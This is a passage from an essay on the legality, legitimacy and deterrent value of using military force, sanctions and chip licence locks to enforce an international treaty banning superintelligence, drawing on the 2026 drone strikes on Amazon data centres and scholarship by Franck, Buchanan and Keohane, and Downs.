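Even if the Charter permitted a strike, the attacker would have to obey a separate body of law on how armies fight. This law binds the aggressor and the victim equally. It applies as soon as one state engages in hostilities with another, so it would cover even a single missile strike on Ruritania's warehouse.

These rules had an early test in March 2026. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Soon afterwards another drone damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain, possibly by landing nearby. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such commercial data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*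 (Abuwasel, 2026). Lawfare reported that Iran argued the American military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre is a civilian object, which nobody may attack, unless it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A centre that processes intelligence for air strikes would meet both conditions, but one that stores personnel files on park rangers would not, even if an army department employed the rangers. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not prove that a particular data centre meets them.

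No public evidence showed that American forces had used the three sites, and American rules normally keep government data in the United States or on military premises. If no military was using the sites or almost certain to use them, Iran broke the law. Just Security reached no final verdict because too few facts were public. But Iranian state television said the attack was meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. An attacker has to establish a building's role before bombing it, and the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the building as civilian if its role remains in doubt.

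These rules would make it very difficult for a government to enforce a ban on superintelligence with military force. Under the MIRI draft, an unauthorised training run above the limit is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, but the law of armed conflict presumes that the data centre is civilian. A private laboratory that trains a model to discover drugs makes no contribution to military action, even if the model might one day kill everyone. A government could point to the laboratory's "purpose", which covers future use, but it would need strong evidence that the armed forces were going to use the system. The law might therefore protect the data centre from attack most clearly in the case that worries MIRI most, an accident by civilians who mean no harm.

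Scher and colleagues mention that another agreement might treat AI data centres as military facilities because of the danger they pose. What happens inside a centre might change if it were put under military command and used for military work, but not merely because a treaty labelled it military.

Others disagree about whether commercial data centres can be lawful targets. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) accepts that data centres supporting military AI may qualify in some circumstances. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Beirut, argues that data centres should not count as lawful targets, but wants governments and companies to take precautions to keep the centres from becoming targets.

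### Counting the harm to civilians

Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant view, the whole building can become a military objective once it makes an effective contribution to military action. The rule of proportionality still forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

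Suppose the Ruritanian army uses half of a data centre and hospitals use the other half. The United States and Israel hold that the attacker need not count damage to the hospitals' servers, because those servers are part of a single military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross would require the attacker to count it. Under both views, the attacker must count patients who would foreseeably die because their doctors lost access to records, but need not count mere inconvenience, such as an hour without a banking app. The law is unsettled on whether a loss of service that causes no physical harm ever counts.

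Such effects are hard to predict from outside. Amazon said in September 2026 that it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged sites, according to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?*, though most customers had recovered by using backups or copies elsewhere. In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex. The centres also housed supercomputers with Nvidia chips, and the strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation. According to mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026), a researcher at RUSI judged that the strikes probably broke humanitarian law, although their purpose was to disrupt military planning and communications.

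Backups also reduce the military advantage of an attack. Just Security notes that destroying one data centre achieves little if the enemy keeps the same military data in others. If Ruritania had saved copies of its half-trained model at a second site, bombing the warehouse might only delay the run, so the attacker could justify fewer civilian deaths.

The rule of proportionality requires an attacker to weigh civilian harm against the concrete military advantage expected from the particular attack, and the general goal of saving the world does not count as such an advantage. Supporters of a strike might answer that no number of deaths in Ruritania could be excessive compared with human extinction, since with eight billion people alive, even a one per cent chance of extinction equals 80 million expected deaths. But if the law allowed this calculation, proportionality would hardly limit anything,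 and a government could destroy a city to stop one training run.

The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. If it could stop the run with a cyberattack or by hitting only the servers involved, it might have to do that instead of destroying the building. The MIRI draft's qualified duty to minimise civilian harm resembles this rule, since what is feasible depends partly on the mission. But the law forbids an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm, even if the mission requires it. The treaty should state this, as a commander might otherwise think Article XII had relaxed the ordinary law.

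### What lawful drafting could achieve

The easiest improvement would be to state that nothing in the treaty authorises force contrary to the UN Charter. This would help protect the chip controls and inspections from a claim that the whole treaty is void. The parties could also promise to report any use of force in self-defence to the Security Council immediately, and to end it once the Council has taken the necessary measures.

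Governments could also make better use of the Security Council. The treaty could require its technical staff to refer a suspected project within a fixed number of days, with the evidence in an agreed form. Governments could draft a resolution in advance that declares such a project a threat to the peace and lists sanctions, followed by force if necessary. The permanent members could still veto it, but they would not first have to debate what a training run is.

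The treaty should authorise force only against states that have joined it, and the clause recording their consent should be much more specific than the one in the Cyprus treaty. The clause could expressly authorise military action, but only to disable AI chips at a site that the treaty's council has found in violation. It could also require the council to approve each strike in advance, and each party's consent could expire on a set date unless renewed. Some lawyers would still argue that a government can withdraw its consent at the last minute, but a state using force under this clause would have a far better legal argument than Turkey had in 1974.

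Parties could also consent to measures other than bombing. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might install kill switches in each other's AI clusters, or fit new chips with locks that disable them unless several countries keep renewing the licence. They also suggest putting important AI infrastructure in third countries. If its owner left the treaty, a host government that had agreed to this could seize or destroy the infrastructure on its own territory, so no other state would need to attack across a border.

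The treaty could also reduce the danger to civilians. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, point out that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians in a war. The MIRI draft already asks parties to avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers, mainly to make inspections easier. Separating them would also keep hospital records out of a building that someone might attack. Scher and colleagues chose not to require sites away from cities, partly because they think a data centre can probably be shut down without much collateral damage. The evidence from the Gulf suggests they should reconsider that choice.

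None of this would make it lawful for the parties to bomb a non-party merely because its research might become dangerous. They could refuse to sell it chips, deny it access to their data centres and ask the UN Security Council to act. If a permanent member vetoed the resolution, the parties could lawfully use force only if they could show that an armed attack was at least imminent.

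## Who decides to use force, and whether others accept the decision

Governments may refuse to accept a decision to use force even when it is lawful. Suppose the Security Council authorised an air strike on Ruritania's warehouse while American companies were training far larger models in Texas. The strike would be lawful, but many governments would see it as the strong punishing the weak. They might then close their airspace to the attackers, stop looking for smuggled chips, or leave the treaty.

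### Why states obey rules that nobody can force on them

Thomas Franck, a professor of international law at New York University, wanted to know why powerful states usually obey rules no one can make them obey. In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), he argued that a rule exerts a "compliance pull" on governments when they believe it was made and is applied through a proper process.

Franck looked for four properties in a rule. It has determinacy if governments can tell what it requires. It has pedigree, which he treated as part of "symbolic validation", if it comes from a recognised source or a long practice. It has coherence if those who apply it treat like cases alike, or can justify the exceptions on principle. It has adherence if it fits the wider legal order, including the accepted rules about who may make and interpret law.

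Franck recognized that simple rules tend to produce absurd results in unusual cases, while subtler rules leave room for excuses unless a trusted body interprets them. The MIRI drafts contain both kinds. The limit of 10^24 operations is simple, and it would apply to many harmless models. The test for using force, "credible evidence" of activities aimed at superintelligence, is much subtler, but the drafts leave each government to interpret it alone.

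If the treaty left force out, its prohibition could still be clear and would fit easily with the UN Charter. But Ruritania could not learn from the text what would happen to a violator, and a government that attacked anyway could not claim that the other parties had agreed to such attacks. Article XII would be clearer on both points, but it fits the Charter badly. Its parties would have negotiated and signed it, which would give it a pedigree among them, though not among outsiders.

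Coherence is the hardest property for Article XII to achieve. If the parties bombed a small cluster in Ruritania but only complained about a larger one in a nuclear-armed country, other governments would conclude that the rule applied only to weak countries. They would blame the attackers for this double standard even if the treaty did not mention force, but under Article XII they would also blame the treaty, and might take its inspections and chip controls less seriously. Franck's account favours writing the powers into the treaty, but it is also a strong argument against using them only on countries that cannot retaliate.

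Franck wrote mainly about rules. Buchanan and Keohane, a philosopher and a political scientist, criticised him for not clearly separating whether people ought to accept something from whether they do. Their own standard applies to institutions. An institution must not persist in violating basic human rights, its conduct must roughly match its stated goals, and it must provide benefits that states could not get without it. It must also supply reliable information, be open enough for others to hold it to account, and be able to revise its goals and methods. They do not require it to be fully just, because people disagree too much about justice and because making the world fairer requires effective institutions.

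If a treaty left out force, its inspectors might pass all these tests, but the tests would not cover the decision to attack, which would belong to whichever government sent the missiles. A treaty that authorised force could at least make some body answerable for that decision. But Buchanan and Keohane argue in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011) that an institution loses legitimacy if its constitution predictably thwarts its own goals. A council meant to prevent superintelligence everywhere would have this defect if the United States and China could each block action against themselves, since their companies are among the most likely to build it.

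The two theories can also conflict. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to revise their rules, and the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website lets the head of the treaty's agency lower the training limit immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Anyone who trains above the limit without permission is presumed to be aiming for superintelligence, so a training run could become grounds for an attack the day after it was legal. Franck would object that nobody can obey a rule that changes overnight. The drafters could satisfy both concerns by letting inspectors apply the new limit at once but requiring a few weeks' notice before anyone could use force to uphold it.

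### Four possible deciders

The MIRI drafts let any party attack without approval, but governments could give the decision to someone else. Except in the last row, the table assumes that the body listed would have to approve a strike beforehand.

| Who decides | Whom could they strike in practice? | Who is safe? | What follows a mistaken strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Countries that no permanent member protects | The five permanent members and their close allies | No fixed remedy, and no court with power to review the decision |
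| Treaty council voting by majority | Countries that lose the vote and cannot retaliate severely | Nuclear-armed states, and countries with enough friends on the council | A review by the same council that approved the strike |
| United States and China together | Countries that neither wants to protect | Both of them and their close allies | Nothing, unless both agree |
| Any party alone, with later review | Countries much weaker than the attacker | Countries that can retaliate severely | Extra monitoring, surrender of AI hardware or a call for sanctions, if the council agrees |

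Buchanan and Keohane criticise the Security Council's lack of openness because its members do their most important bargaining in secret, although the members might never reach agreement in public. They also object that permanent members face few consequences for using the veto irresponsibly. They still judge the Council legitimate, partly because research suggests that UN peacekeeping works, but they deny that only the Council may authorise force. If it keeps blocking justified interventions and cannot reform itself, they think states may try to create a better alternative, provided that the attempt has a reasonable chance of success and an acceptably low risk of harm.

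The original argument concerned genocide and similar atrocities. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could adapt it, but it would be weaker. Unlike a genocide, which has victims and witnesses, a training run may have harmed nobody, so outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether an intervention the Council blocked was justified or pointless.

The political scientist Inis Claude, quoted in Buchanan and Keohane's *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), defended the veto by comparing it to a fuse in an electrical circuit. He thought it was safer for the Council to be unable to act when great powers are in sharp conflict. A vote to bomb a data centre in Texas or Shanghai could start the kind of war that the UN's founders wanted to prevent. This is a good reason to let a great power block an attack on itself, but it hardly explains why that power should also be able to protect an ally's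 data centre or stop an inquiry into its own air strikes.

Majority voting would end the great powers' legal immunity, but they would still be protected in practice. Eight members of a fifteen-member council could vote to destroy a computing cluster in Texas, but no sensible government would carry out the attack. They could more realistically vote for extra inspections there or call for sanctions. Majority voting would therefore allow milder penalties to be applied more equally than force.

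Votes can also be bought. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent on average while the country held a rotating seat on the Security Council. The ten elected members of an AI council would probably receive more aid too.

A decision that needs the agreement of two rivals might be harder to buy. If Washington and Beijing both thought that Ruritania's warehouse was dangerous, neither could easily be using that claim as a pretext to gain ground on the other. But they share an interest in staying ahead of everyone else, so their agreement would be less reassuring if the target were a promising Indian or French competitor.

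Letting any party act alone would be faster, but the council could also decide in time. Ruritania's 2,000 chips would need about 15 days to reach the limit. Under the website draft, the council is already expected to decide urgent rule changes after seeking consensus for no more than 24 hours, and it could decide on a strike as quickly. Secrecy is a better reason to bypass the council, since one of its fifteen governments might warn Ruritania, which could then copy its half-trained model and move it elsewhere. A few members could approve the strike on behalf of the rest, though Ruritania would then have to trust an even smaller group.

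Buchanan and Keohane describe another arrangement, designed to protect fragile democracies from coups, in which a government chooses in advance which states may intervene on its territory and in what circumstances. The government could cancel the arrangement at will, and the Security Council could cancel it by nine votes, with no veto. Applied to AI, this would let Ruritania authorise Brazil and Japan to destroy illegal chips while excluding a neighbour that had long wanted its coal mines. Ruritania might sign such a clause far more readily than Article XII. However, a government planning to build superintelligence could cancel first. Drafters could require several months' notice and inspections during that period.

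### Making both sides answer for their mistakes

Buchanan and Keohane made their most detailed proposal for controlling attackers in 2004. They thought preventive force could be justified only within institutions that held both sides to account.

*The Preventive Use of Force* proposes that a government that wants to attack first sign a contract with a diverse group of states. The government would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial review after the attack. The reviewers would examine whether its claims had been accurate and its actions proportionate. If they found against the government, it would face sanctions. If they found the attack justified, the states that had opposed it would face sanctions.

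Several details were meant to stop powerful states from escaping the review and its penalties. An attacker could place assets in escrow beforehand, so that it could not refuse to pay compensation. The agreements that ended the American hostage crisis in Iran in 1981 used escrow in this way. An attacker that occupied the country would lose much of its power to make decisions there if the review went against it. The Council could agree at the start to treat votes on the review and its penalties as procedural, so that they would require nine votes and could not be vetoed.

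This goes well beyond Article 51 of the UN Charter, under which a government that uses force in self-defence reports its own actions. It is also much stricter than the MIRI drafts, which provide for a later review but do not mention compensation. A party can complain to the treaty's council about misuse of force, but Ruritania could not, because it is not a party.

Suppose the United States asks to bomb a warehouse in Ruritania and China objects. Under a penalty rule, China would be penalized if investigators later found 2,000 linked chips and training code in the ruins, and the United States would be penalized if they found a bank's servers. Both governments would then have a reason to study the evidence before taking a position, whereas a country can now veto without penalty.

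This symmetry partly fails for superintelligence. If China blocked the strike and Ritania then built a system that killed everyone, nobody would be left to penalize China. If no disaster followed, China would look right even if the risk had been one in five. The reviewers would have to judge whether each government had reasoned well from the evidence it had at the time. Buchanan and Keohane did want them to consider reasonableness as well as fact, but reviewers find it hard to set aside an outcome they already know.

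Under the 2004 proposal, if the Security Council refused to authorise an attack, the government seeking it could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would have its own procedures for holding members to account. By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane had become sceptical of such coalitions. China and Russia would probably see one as a military alliance against them, and one prominent version ruled out attacks by members on each other. A coalition of democracies would be an especially poor judge of AI projects, because it would include one of the two leading AI powers and exclude the other.

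Steven Lee's *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) disputes Buchanan and Keohane's argument that preventive force can sometimes be justified. Supporters of an AI treaty could partly justify attacking a member on the grounds that it broke its promise by starting a forbidden training run, but Ruritania never made that promise.

Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?*, doubted that any institution could be certain enough about a future threat to justify an attack. He argued that even a precise attack would almost inevitably kill civilians, and that these deaths are far more certain than the harm the attack is supposed to prevent. He expected governments considering war to withhold some of what they knew. He also pointed out that Buchanan's suggestion to exclude states with recent records of serious human rights violations would rule out nearly every state likely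 to use the institution, including the United States.

### Secret evidence and a destroyed building

An attack on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan shows how these problems can combine. In August 1998, about two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa factory in Khartoum. US officials said a soil sample secretly collected nearby contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the United States saw no need and none went. Some American officials later doubted the evidence. The factory's owner sued for compensation, but American courts refused to decide whether the attack had been a mistake.

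Investigators of a bombed data centre might do better, because chips have serial numbers, suppliers keep sales records, and a large training run uses a great deal of electricity. Staff may also have kept copies of the code. From these traces, investigators could establish whether Ruritania had a covered cluster, and perhaps how much computation it had completed, but not what the finished model would have been able to do. The treaty's numerical limits would help, because reviewers could decide whether Ruritania had exceeded a limit without deciding whether it had nearly built superintelligence.

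The original intelligence would remain a problem, since a government will not publish the name of its spy. Before the strike, it could give the reviewers its evidence in a sealed file and publish a digital fingerprint of the file that would reveal any later changes. A few people with security clearance could open the file afterwards. Sanctions already have a similar arrangement. Since 2009 an independent ombudsperson has reviewed requests for removal from the Security Council's al-Qaeda blacklist, and some governments have agreed to share confidential information with the office. Buchanan and Keohane's *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime* proposed an ombudsperson for drone strikes, with broad authority to investigate and publicise abuses, and would have required governments to justify particular strikes in public.

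This would not stop a government from depositing only the evidence that helped its case. The treaty could discourage that by letting the reviewers rule against an attacker that withheld relevant files or kept reviewers away from the site. They could also rule against a target that hid its surviving chips. The attacker could also choose a method that preserves more evidence, such as sabotaging a cooling system, which leaves the computers in place for inspectors to examine.

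Victims of a strike would still need someone to compensate them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and declared that Iraq was entitled to redress, but Israel never paid. When American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and later $28 million for the building. Sudan, which unlike China was not a permanent member of the Security Council, received nothing after the United States bombed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in 1998.

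Escrow would help a country like Sudan most, because compensation would not depend on the attacker's goodwill. But money alone would hardly restrain a rich attacker. Ruritania's chips cost just over $60 million, which the American government could easily afford. After a mistaken strike, the treaty could also suspend the attacker's right to act without approval, or make the attacker surrender some of its own AI hardware.

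### The complaint of countries without frontier AI

A minister in Kenya might reasonably ask why the countries that created the danger should police everyone else. Kenya has built no frontier models and earned little from them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead the coalition and could bomb a Kenyan data centre, but Kenya could not realistically do the same to them.

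Governments have made related complaints about AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or strength, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governance should also ensure access for all, especially in the global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for the UN to have a central role in AI governance. These statements concern access and rule-making, so they are only indirect evidence of how the same governments would respond to a clause on air strikes. China's position is also awkward, because a council it shared with the United States would be the sort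 of exclusive group it has criticised.

The complaint about rule-making has a factual basis. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had not taken part in any of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

Defenders of the treaty can reply that the United States and China would give up the most by stopping, because they have the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the costs. This is a real concession, but applying the same limit to everyone's future training would preserve existing inequalities. American and Chinese companies could keep using models they had already trained with far more than 10^24 operations, while a Kenyan company could not train an equivalent. The website draft gives parties no right to use another country's models without the owner's permission.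 It also lets two-thirds of the council approve larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, an exception that countries with big AI companies would be best placed to use.

Sharing the benefits could reduce this inequality. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In the website draft, members fund the agency on a scale based on UN contributions, so rich countries would pay most of its costs. But contributions to help other members develop safe uses of AI are voluntary. A fairer treaty would make some of that help compulsory. It could require the owners of the most capable existing models to offer members supervised access at a low price, which might be more useful to a Kenyan hospital than another promise of technical assistance.

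Seats on the council would give poorer countries some control over enforcement. Under the website draft, every party has one vote in the conference that elects ten of the fifteen council members, and those ten could outvote all five permanent members. Scher and colleagues prefer to start with two members because a small council can respond faster, and they expect to add states with significant power or leverage over AI. Under that approach, the Netherlands might join long before Kenya because ASML is based there. But if any party could still strike without approval, then even with ten elected seats, these countries could vote only on what to do afterwards.

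Buchanan and Keohane point out that weak states usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from powerful states dominating those institutions. Kenya might therefore be safer under an unequal treaty than without one. But they also argue that a state's consent means little when refusing would seriously harm it. If Kenya signed because it would otherwise lose access to AI chips, its signature would be poor evidence that it thought the terms were fair.

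## Whether a written threat is believed and obeyed

Even if the threat against Ruritania were lawful and backed by a fair council, the Ruritanian government might start its training run because it doubted that anyone would carry it out. It might also obey the ban without any threat, as governments obey many of their treaties. Scholars of international relations have argued since the early 1990s about why states comply and how much penalties matter.

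### Why states keep their promises

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that governments generally try to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this or the opposite assumption, that states cheat whenever it suits them. But they find it plausible, partly because officials have too little time to reconsider every obligation, so they follow the rule unless somebody makes a strong case for breaking it. Governments also spend years negotiating treaties and don't have to sign one that damages their interests.

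On this view, most apparent violations happen because the treaty's wording was ambiguous, the government lacked the money or expertise to control its own companies, or the economy needed longer to adjust. Chayes and Chayes would reserve coercion for the few egregious cases and respond to the rest with technical help, better ways of settling disputes, and persistent demands for an explanation. A government that runs out of excuses must either comply or openly defy its treaty partners, which even powerful states find uncomfortable. Other scholars call this the managerial school.

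Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that a good compliance record may show only that governments choose easy treaties. They imagine a school board member who finds that her district's orchestras make few mistakes despite cutting rehearsals by 75 per cent. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to simpler music. To judge a treaty, we need to know its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. They cite research suggesting that even the Montreal Protocol largely recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

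Their model has two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff and promise to reduce it. Either can gain by cheating while the other complies, and the victim can retaliate by suspending its own reduction. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent. As the promised cut grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, and beyond about 37 per cent even the threat of permanent retaliation would not deter cheating. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning applies to any agreement that tempts its members to cheat. Delayed retaliation is less reliable for a ban on superintelligence than for a trade agreement, because a country that has built superintelligence may be too powerful to punish a year later.

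Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reported a correlation of 0.74 (out of a maximum of 1) between depth, meaning how much an agreement demands, and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements. Governments that took a problem seriously may have written both demanding rules and strong penalties, so the correlation doesn't prove that the penalties made the rules work. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. For other treaties, including those on security, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed likely to help. These findings are evidence against a ban without enforcement provisions, though they offer little support for air strikes.

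A ban on superintelligence would be shallow for Kenya, which has no frontier developers to stop, and very deep for the United States and China. Some violations would still suit the managerial approach. A cloud company might not realise several customers were sharing one large training run, or a poor country might have nobody qualified to inspect its data centres. In either case the government would need help, and bombing it would be absurd. Ruritania, however, broke the ban deliberately when it bought 2,000 chips through front companies and hid them under a warehouse. Chayes and Chayes themselves point out that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Any state can likewise refrain from starting its own superintelligence project.

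They also argue that a treaty can survive a good deal of cheating, as a speed limit survives drivers who exceed it by ten miles an hour. They expect governments to be stricter about security, however, and a single successful superintelligence project could make everyone else's compliance worthless. But the MIRI drafts set their training limit far below the level the drafters think dangerous, so the parties could forgive a small excess and still treat a run a hundred times larger as an emergency.

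### How likely must punishment be?

In the basic condition for deterrence, *p* × *q* × *C* > *G*, the violator keeps its gain even after punishment. Suppose instead that punishment also stops the project. Let *d* be the chance that others detect it (previously *p*), *e* the chance that they then punish it (previously *q*), *L* the violator's loss from punishment (previously *C*) and *G* its gain from success. The violator succeeds unless others both detect and punish the project, so the threat deters if

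*d* × *e* × *L* > (1 − *d* × *e*) × *G*.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the gain is 100 and the chance of detection is 0.8. The violator would lose 300 from an air strike and 100 from sanctions.

| Threat | Chance of punishment after detection | Expected loss | Expected gain | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike that governments seldom carry out | 0.2 | 48 | 84 | No |
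| Air strike that they carry out more often | 0.35 | 84 | 72 | Yes |
| Sanctions that stop the project | 0.9 | 72 | 28 | Yes |
| Sanctions that the project survives | 0.9 | 72 | 100 | No |

The threat of an air strike deters a violator only if the chance of punishment after detection exceeds about 0.31. Advocates of a military clause can therefore claim that writing force into the treaty might make the difference if it raised the chance from 0.2 to 0.35, though a rise to 0.3 would not be enough. They can also point to the last row, where the violator is sanctioned and still comes out 28 ahead. Ruritania's government might accept years of poverty in exchange for superintelligence.

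Their opponents can reply that sanctions a third as painful deter well if they stop enough projects. With these numbers, stopping four in every ten that they hit would be enough. The argument over sanctions is therefore largely about whether Ruritania still needs foreign chips or repairs to finish its run.

The model also shows why threats alone may fail. If the gain were 1,000 instead of 100, an air strike would deter only if the chance of punishment exceeded 0.96. Sanctions would not deter even if they followed every detection and always stopped the project. But stopping a project protects other countries even if the threat deterred no one. In the table, the sanctions that work would end 72 per cent of attempted projects, while the rarely used air strike would end only 16 per cent.

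### Would writing it down make an attack more likely?

Military alliances offer some evidence on how often governments keep a written promise to fight. Leeds and colleagues reported in 2000 that allies had honoured about 75 per cent of such commitments in war. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to cover 1816 to 2003 and found a rate of 50 per cent, falling from 66 per cent before 1945 to 22 per cent afterwards. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* puts the overall rate at about two-thirds over two centuries. It also finds a lower rate since 1945, particularly for alliances with several members, though a few closely related cases account for the low rate in that group.

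The model's result depends heavily on which period's rate is used. If governments bombed forbidden data centres 50 per cent of the time, the threat would deter, because the expected loss of 120 would exceed the expected gain of 60. At the post-war rate of 22 per cent it would fail, because the expected loss would be about 53 and the expected gain about 82. But the record may make alliances look less reliable than they are. An aggressor tends to attack countries whose allies it expects not to fight, so the most convincing alliances may never be tested.

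Even so, Article XII of the MIRI drafts is a much weaker commitment than an alliance, because it permits a party to strike but does not require it to, and others may doubt the evidence for a strike. The lawyer Andrew Blandford argues that states that violate security commitments damage their reputations, and that rivals respond by arming themselves, forming hostile alliances and refusing informal cooperation. Under Article XII, Ruritania would risk these responses if it joined the ban and then violated it, but the United States would not risk them by choosing not to strike Ruritania's warehouse.

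The drafters could put the enforcers' reputation at stake by changing "may" to "shall" in the military clause. Few governments would accept that, and a president who had accepted it might still refuse to bomb a nuclear-armed country. He would have to weigh the danger of the training run against the danger of retaliation, and the treaty would change neither. Backing down might cause him to lose some credibility, but that would matter less than the several cities he could lose to retaliation. A military clause therefore seems most likely to change the response to a country that has no nuclear weapons and no powerful protector, but the threat against such a country was already fairly believable.

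An attacker may also need other countries' bases, airspace and intelligence. The political scientists Nieman and Gibler find that allies are more likely to abandon their commitments when the strategic environment is riskier, and an air strike that might start a nuclear war would test those commitments severely. Treaty membership might not help much either. Destroying the warehouse would make every member safer, but nearly all of them would prefer another state to do it. Downs notes that when everyone shares the benefit of enforcement, each state has less reason to punish a violator as membership grows.

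Self-interest may also explain weak commitments. Downs and colleagues argue that political leaders keep trade penalties fairly low because they expect to want to break the rules one day, for instance when a recession makes a protected industry's support valuable. Washington and Beijing might have similar reasons to keep the word "may", since each would want to deter the other without agreeing to accept an air strike if its own laboratories neared a breakthrough.

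Formal penalties can still show that governments are serious. Downs suggests that domestic companies are more willing to accept an agreement if its supporters can point to a fixed procedure and a strong penalty for foreign cheats. An American AI company would ask what would happen to a Chinese rival that ignored the ban. Its managers might find an automatic loss of chip supplies more convincing than a right to bomb Shanghai if they didn't expect anyone to use that right.

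Unwritten penalties can also work. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai, citing work by Downs and colleagues, notes that the expectation of punishment helped uphold some U.S.-Soviet arms agreements that had no formal enforcement clause. Each side knew the other could resume building weapons. The same expectation would be less reassuring under an AI ban, because retaliation in kind would restart the AI race.

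### Penalties that take effect by default

Governments can make a threat more believable by arranging for the penalty to take effect unless they agree to stop it. Under the trade system that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), either side in a dispute could block retaliation, and the system authorised sanctions only once. WTO members reversed this rule in the 1990s. If a country loses a case and neither changes its policy nor pays compensation, the WTO authorises retaliation unless every member votes against doing so. Downs and colleagues believe this change led governments to accept deeper trade commitments.

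An AI treaty could automatically suspend chip exports to any country that refused a challenge inspection, and restore them only when inspectors were satisfied. A rival could then no longer protect Ruritania simply by delaying a vote. But a powerful state can disable such a system, as the United States did at the WTO. It blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few judges to hear cases. Governments that lost a case could then stall the ruling by appealing.

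Rules for oil tankers provide another model. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but captains discharged 3 to 30 times the legal amount because nobody could watch them all. In 1978 governments instead agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, which keep it from mixing with oil. Almost every shipowner complied. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to the rule being easy to check, while Downs and colleagues emphasise that a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

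Both explanations are probably right, and both support putting licence locks in AI chips. An official who suspected cheating would only need to withhold the licence renewal. Because nobody would have to send a bomber, punishment after detection could become almost certain, and the project would stop as well. This would not help with Ruritania's existing H100s, which have no lock, or with chips made outside the coalition. Engineers might also find a way around the locks.

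Air strikes should never be automatic. Intelligence from satellites and informants can be wrong, and an embargo on an innocent country is much easier to reverse than an air strike. Mistaken punishment may also start a cycle of retaliation. Measurable violations, such as a refusal to admit inspectors or a missing chip, could trigger automatic trade penalties, but people would still need to examine the evidence before deciding to use force.

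Some governments would rather keep the whole response vague, because they would then lose less credibility if they did nothing. A precise threat that nobody carried out would encourage the next violator. But deterrence depends on what a potential violator believes, and a vague threat makes it easier to believe that nobody will attack. A government that has already spent billions on a secret project may be especially willing to believe this.

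### Driving projects into hiding

A threat can also reduce the chance of detection. Suppose the treaty's military clause raised the chance of a strike to 0.35 but also led violators to hide their projects better, so that the chance of detection fell from 0.8 to 0.7. The expected loss would fall to 73.5 and the expected gain would rise to 75.5, so the threat would stop deterring violators even though governments had become more willing to carry it out.

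Ruritania might split its 2,000 chips among 125 buildings, with 16 in each, so that no single building contained a covered cluster. Training across the buildings would be slower, though, and inspectors who discovered the links could count the chips together. Ruritania might also bury the chips in a mountain, or put them beside a hospital in the hope of deterring an attack. There might also be fewer informants. The engineer who reported the warehouse might have kept quiet if she had expected a missile to kill her former colleagues on the night shift.

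Countries would also have more reason to fear inspections. Daley draws on an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that the access needed to reassure a rival can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later war. Under a treaty that permitted air strikes, a foreign air force could use a report on a data centre's cooling system to choose where to aim. Countries that intended to obey might resist inspections, and it would then be harder to tell them from countries that were cheating.

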